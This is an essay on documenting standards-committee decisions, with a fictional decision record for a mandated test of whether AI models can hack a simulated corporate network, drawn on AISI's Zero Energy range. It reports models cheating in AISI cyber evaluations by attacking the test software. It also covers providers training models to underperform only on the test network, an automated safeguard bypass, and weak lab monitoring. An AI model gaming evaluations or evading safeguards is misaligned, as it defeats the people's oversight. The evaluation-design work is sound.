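A reason written after the decision can still be useful, because outsiders can check whether it is true and whether it supports the decision, whatever the panel's motives were. If a panel justifies a drug by its low price, for example, people can ask it to reconsider when the price triples. GRADE also rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation, so if a panel makes a strong recommendation for political reasons when the evidence is weak, others can find the mismatch. The panel could hide the mismatch by inflating the certainty rating, but anyone with the same studies could redo the rating.

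Some panels now record their views earlier. For *Recommendations for the treatment of rheumatoid arthritis in Saudi Arabia*, members commented on the draft tables and voted on each criterion before the meeting, then discussed those votes and voted again. If a panel kept and published both sets of votes, readers could see which judgements had changed, though not whether members had privately agreed before the first vote. But members who changed their votes could expect questions, and the conformity that economists found at the Federal Reserve suggests that this might make some members reluctant to change them.

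Panels can also record their disagreements. Under the *EAES Clinical Practice Guideline 2026 Protocol*, the panel for a guideline on a disorder of the gullet needs 80 per cent agreement when it cannot be unanimous, and will document any issue that falls short of that threshold.

### What a technical committee could use

Much of the table would work for a helmet test. The committee would have to name the comparison, such as a drop of 1.5 metres against one of 2 metres. It could then record the injury data separately from its assumptions and write in the feasibility row that laboratories' towers were too short. "Don't know" would also be useful for committees that now have to choose between giving a reason and saying nothing.

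GRADE's starting levels would work badly for technical standards. Nobody has randomly assigned cyclists to helmets that passed different drop tests, and a committee choosing a safety test for AI models would be in much the same position. Most of the evidence on a technical test would start at low or have no obvious starting level, so the ratings would barely distinguish a careful experiment from a guess. Bracchiglione and colleagues report that public health panels already have this difficulty, because randomised trials are scarce in their field and sometimes unsuitable. *Conducting evidence synthesis and developing evidence based advice in public health* (2025) also found a shortage of methods for combining laboratory research and for making rapid decisions.

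Some of the reasons for lowering a rating, especially indirectness, would still apply. The cigarette machine, which left the filter holes open, gave precise and repeatable readings, but they were indirect evidence of what a smoker inhales. A committee required to rate indirectness would have had to discuss the holes.

Medical panels may wait years for a trial, but technical committees can often put the same product through two rival tests and compare the results, as BRE did with its cladding panel in 2001. The comparison shows whether the choice of test matters, though not which test better predicts harm in real use.

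Conditional recommendations are harder for standards committees to copy, because a doctor can decide that conditional advice doesn't suit a particular patient, but a manufacturer can't sell a helmet that fails a mandated test. A committee with weak evidence could make the test optional at first, or mandate it with an early review date and name the missing study that would settle the question.

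## A decision record for a mandated AI safety test

The clause in this section is fictional. It would require a developer to test, before release, whether an AI model with its safeguards switched off can break into a simulated company network, and the model would have to stay under a stated limit. The test is similar to one that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran in November 2026.

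### A network that lasted one test

AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, reports results from its hardest range so far. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI did not plant a way in, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

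The model starts with a connection to the network but no password. To succeed, it must obtain the "hash" of the research administrator's password, a scrambled version that an attacker can often use to log in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models received no instructions beyond this goal.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the older GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every run.

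AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the range, and "it was solved the first time we used it", it said in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

A wrongly configured router made the test easier by letting the models reach internal servers without first breaking into the computers that face the outside world. AISI's review missed the error. The next version will fix it and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. AISI also disclosed that nobody was defending the network, and that it had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because the feature didn't work well in the simulation.

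This openness matters even more for a mandated test, where one wrong setting can decide whether a provider may sell its model. A provider will search the set-up for mistakes if its model fails, but has no reason to if it passes. The laboratory should therefore log every departure from the specified set-up and look for errors as carefully after a pass as after a fail.

### Formats that already exist

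Software teams often write an architecture decision record when they make a choice that would be hard to reverse. Michael Nygard, a software engineer, popularised the format in *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). Each record is a page or two long and gives the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including the unwelcome ones. If the team changes its mind, it keeps the old record, marks it as superseded and writes a new one.

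The developers of the programming language Python list rejected ideas in their proposals, with reasons, so that anyone who has the same idea can see what they would have to argue against. In 2018, for example, the developers considered using the word "as" for a new operation, but rejected it because "as" already had other meanings in the language.

These formats are short enough for volunteers to use, but they suit people who mostly trust each other. They have no standard entry for participants' employers or for overruled objections. The record below adds both. It also separates evidence from judgement, as medical panels do in their Evidence to Decision tables.

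Another addition to the decision record comes from the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. The European Commission normally consults the public and assesses the likely impact before it proposes important laws, but it can exempt urgent proposals. In November 2025 Anjinho found maladministration in how the Commission had handled several urgent proposals. She wanted it to record who sought an exemption, on what grounds, and who granted it. Standards bodies also take shortcuts, such as the package that CEN and CENELEC adopted for the AI Act standards, and recording the same three details would show who was responsible for each shortcut.

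### The record

*This is an illustration. The committee, its members, its dates and its limit are invented, but the findings attributed to AISI are real.*

**Record 7, version 1. In force from 1 March 2027.**

1. **What did the committee decide?** An independent laboratory lets the model attack reference network 1.0 with its safeguards off. It makes 14 runs from outside the network and 14 from an employee's computer inside it. Each run ends after 72 hours or 300 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The laboratory tries its standard settings and the provider's own on practice tasks, and uses whichever work better. A run succeeds if the model obtains the research administrator's password hash without human help and without leaving the network. The limit is a success rate of 20 per cent from either position, and a model stays under it if all 28 runs fail.

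2. **Which alternatives did it consider?**
   - *Short hacking puzzles.* These are cheaper, but the best models already solve nearly all of them.
   - *Attacks on real products.* These are more realistic, but manufacturers repair the flaws that a model finds, so the next model would face a different test.
   - *A network with defenders on duty.* The result would depend on how good the defenders were that week. The committee will run a trial before the first review.
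   - *A limit of 5 per cent.* This would take 59 runs from each position. The only accredited laboratory has four copies of the network, so it would need 90 days for each model instead of 21.

3. **On what evidence?**
   - *Length of a run.* GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours in AISI's test, so a two-day limit could stop a capable model just before it succeeded.
   - *Number of runs.* A model that succeeds one time in five has a 4.4 per cent chance of failing 14 times in a row (0.8¹⁴). With 13 runs the chance would be 5.5 per cent, and the committee wanted it below 5.
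   - *The 20 per cent limit.* This is a guess. The committee assumed that a model which usually fails would alert a real company before it succeeded, but has no study that tests this.
   - *Known drawback.* A model that succeeds only one time in 20 would still fail this test about half the time from each position.

4. **Who took part, and for whom?** Four of the 11 members work for companies that must pass the test, and two for companies that sell such tests. Three work for governments, one for a university and one for a consumer organisation. A government member proposed the 20 per cent limit. The government members also asked for a comment period of 30 days instead of 60, because two models on the market had already broken into a similar network. The chair of the technical board agreed on 8 January 2027.

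5. **Which objections did people make, and how did the committee answer them?** Two members who work for providers voted against the clause. They argued that customers only get the model with its safeguards on, so the clause could ban a product that is safe in use. The committee answered that a thief could run a stolen copy without safeguards, and that in February 2026 AISI described an automated way of getting past those of the best-defended systems. It will reconsider if independent testers spend six months trying to break a provider's safeguards and fail.

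6. **What would reopen the decision?** The committee will review the clause by 1 September 2027. It will do so earlier if models from two companies succeed in every run, if a model that anyone can download exceeds the limit, if a model that passed breaks into a real company without help, or if the log shows an error that may have changed a result.

The 20 per cent limit is the weakest part of this record. If each attempt costs $168, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run did, a criminal whose model succeeds one time in five would pay about $840 for each success. The limit is reassuring only if the failed attempts set off alarms and somebody responds. Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the NCSC, thinks companies could detect such attacks but doubts that this will help unless they react in time, Diario TI reports. Committees may be reluctant to publish the word "guess", but researchers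 can use it to identify which study to do next.

The two dissenters also have a serious point. OpenAI had already released both Astra models, with safeguards, when AISI published its results. A clause like this could have kept the models off the market, even though much of the public risk depends on how well the safeguards work. The committee's answer is reasonable, but figures on how often attackers get past the safeguards would strengthen it.

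A limit without a number would be harder to check. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability covers a model that can, for example, "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". OpenAI uses this threshold to decide on its own precautions, where some flexibility is useful. But if the law relied on it, a company and a regulator could argue for months about what "hardened" means.

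The choice of test matters at least as much as the numerical limit. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short, well-defined challenges at least once. On real software and hardware, it solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones. A committee would have passed GPT-6 Astra if it had set its limit at the Elite challenges, but failed it if it had chosen Zero Energy.

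### Settings that can triple a score

The clause in the record covers the model's settings because changing them can affect a result more than switching to a new model does. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, connects models to the games with two kinds of "harness" software. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other uses features designed by the model's provider to preserve the model's earlier reasoning between steps.

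ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the provider's features. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 and 100 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). ARC Prize reports the two kinds of result separately because they measure different things.

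OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games when the company turned on two settings. If a standard had set a limit of 25 per cent, the same model could have passed or failed depending on the settings. OpenAI wanted the higher score to count, but a provider facing a safety limit would want the lower one. Under the invented clause, the laboratory therefore chooses the settings and must use the ones that work better.

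The clause allows 300 million tokens, about four times what GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used, because AISI has found that models can do more when evaluators let them use more computing power. AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone at the laboratory has to read the logs of every successful run to check that the model attacked the network rather than the software running the test.

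A committee could take much of this detail from guidance that NIST is preparing. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the draft, AI 800-2, which covers how to define the purpose of an evaluation, run it, and analyse and report the results. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, but had apparently not published a final version by early December. Other guidance already relies on the draft. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, leaves tests of AI agents largely to other publications, including AI 800-2. A record that cites AI 800-2 should give the date of the draft, because the final text may differ.

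The draft covers how to test well, so a committee would still have to decide how much hacking ability is too much. NIST's handling of comments on the draft is also a poor model. The centre responsible "does not plan to publish this feedback", although it warns that the emails may be subject to public disclosure. This is less open than NIST's approach to cryptography, where it promised after the Dual_EC_DRBG affair to disclose the comments on its draft standards.

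Some commenters have published their own letters. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses how reliably AI agents perform. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups welcomed the draft and suggested ways to strengthen it. But unless NIST publishes a disposition of comments with the final version, readers won't know why it accepted or rejected the commenters' suggestions.

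### Why six months

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the faster rate, the length would more than double in six months and grow about 7,000-fold in the five years ISO allows before a standard's first review, though nobody can forecast that far ahead.

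Even six months leaves little time, because a new network like Zero Energy takes five months to build. The committee would have to order the replacement almost as soon as it adopted the first network. Otherwise it might discover in September that the test no longer worked and have no replacement until the following spring.

Models that anyone can download could force an earlier review. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects some of them to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. Once criminals can download such a model, a ban on selling a similar one protects fewer people. The committee should then have to explain why the limit is still worthwhile.

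### What the committee can keep secret

Publishing everything about a test like this would be irresponsible. The logs of a successful run may describe an attack that works on real companies. A provider that had the network's plans could also train its model to do badly only on that network, and so pass the test without making the model any safer.

An attacker would learn little from the record above, because AISI has already published a description of the network, the goal, the cost of a run and its own mistake with the router. The committee can keep the dangerous material in a sealed annex and have an independent reader check it.

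| Part | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public record | The six answers, the log of set-up errors and a list of the annex's contents | Anyone, from the day the draft goes out for comment |
| Sealed annex | Network plans, full logs, attack techniques and companies' confidential data | The committee, the laboratory, the independent reader and any appeal panel |
| Reader's statement | Whether the annex supports the public reasons, and what changed the reader's view | Anyone |

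The committee should give a reason for keeping each item in the annex secret and a date or event that ends the secrecy. It could release the network plans when it retires the network, much as the Federal Reserve publishes its transcripts after a delay. An attack technique might have to stay secret until companies have repaired the weakness it exploits.

The reader is necessary because sealed evidence can contradict the public evidence. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported an example in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had concluded that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its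 report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR worked under tighter restrictions when it later investigated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's report, says that Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

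These terms are a good minimum for the reader of a standards committee's annex. The reader should also be free to tell the public whether the sealed material made them think better or worse of the test, which would reveal very little of the material itself. Steve Lipner proposed something similar for classified advice to NIST.

When Anthropic gave METR staff employee-level access in October, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The reader of an annex has the much smaller job of checking a few stated reasons against one file. But a reader can still miss things, or come to depend on the companies for future work. The public authority that relies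 on the standard should therefore choose and pay the reader, for a fixed term.

### How much work it takes

No committee has timed the writing of a record like this one, so the hours below are a rough estimate. They assume that the editor writes the record while the committee is deciding, rather than reconstructing the discussion later.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Editor writes up the decision, alternatives and evidence | 8 |
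| Editor and dissenters agree on the wording of the objection; editor drafts the answer | 4 |
| Secretary records interests and exemptions | 1 |
| Eleven members check the text, half an hour each | 5.5 |
| Laboratory prepares and lists the annex | 3 |
| Independent reader checks the annex and writes the statement | 16 |
| **Total** | **37.5** |

That is about one working week for a clause that could keep a product off the market. A record for a helmet's drop height needs no annex or reader, so it would take 18.5 hours. Most clauses in a standard need no record at all, because nobody will go to court over a definition or the layout of a test report. A committee could limit the records to its choice of tests, pass marks, sample sizes, and anything that drew a formal objection. Ten records without annexes would take 185 hours, or about five weeks of one person's time.

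This is still too much to ask of a volunteer who has one free evening to read the draft, so the standards body would probably have to pay an editor. If the work fell to whichever member had time, that member would often work for a large provider and would be writing the official account of a dispute about their own employer.

### The record in use

Suppose a model passes the test in April 2027, and in June it breaks into a hospital supplier's network without human help. The supplier's insurer wants to know why the test didn't catch it. Its investigator starts with the unusual choice of 14 runs. She finds in the record that 14 is the smallest number that gives a model with a 20 per cent success rate less than a 5 per cent chance of passing from one position, which she can check on a calculator.

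According to the record, the committee chose 20 per cent because the laboratory had four copies of the network and because the committee guessed that failed attempts would alert the company. The supplier's logs show that the model failed nine times before it got in and that nobody noticed. The guess was wrong in at least one case, so the sixth entry now requires the committee to review the clause. By contrast, nobody at BRE could explain the 15 minutes in the cladding test, so if a fire had spread faster than expected, nobody could have told from it which assumption was wrong.

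The investigator also asks the independent reader to check the set-up log for the April test. If the laboratory left on a protection that the specification required it to switch off, the model may have passed because of that error and not because of the limit.

Someone could object to the decision before anything went wrong. ISO's rules allow only national bodies to appeal, so this example assumes a procedure that lets anyone dispute a stated reason and gives the committee 30 days to reply. A university security group writes in May that the laboratory now has 20 copies of the network. A 5 per cent limit would therefore take 18 days to test instead of 90, less than the 21 days the committee originally accepted. The group asks for the lower limit because the reason for rejecting it no longer applies.

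The committee can't answer that 59 runs would take too long, but it could reply that with 59 runs, even a model that succeeds one time in 100 would fail the test about 45 per cent of the time from each position. The group might answer that 100 attempts at $168 each cost $16,800, which is not much for a criminal gang. Both sides would then be arguing about how rare a successful attack has to be, and anyone could follow the argument.

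They might settle on 10 per cent, which requires 29 runs from each position and takes nine days. The committee would publish version 2 of the record and mark version 1 as superseded. It would keep the 5 per cent limit among the rejected alternatives, but replace the old reason about the laboratory's equipment with the new one about models that rarely succeed.
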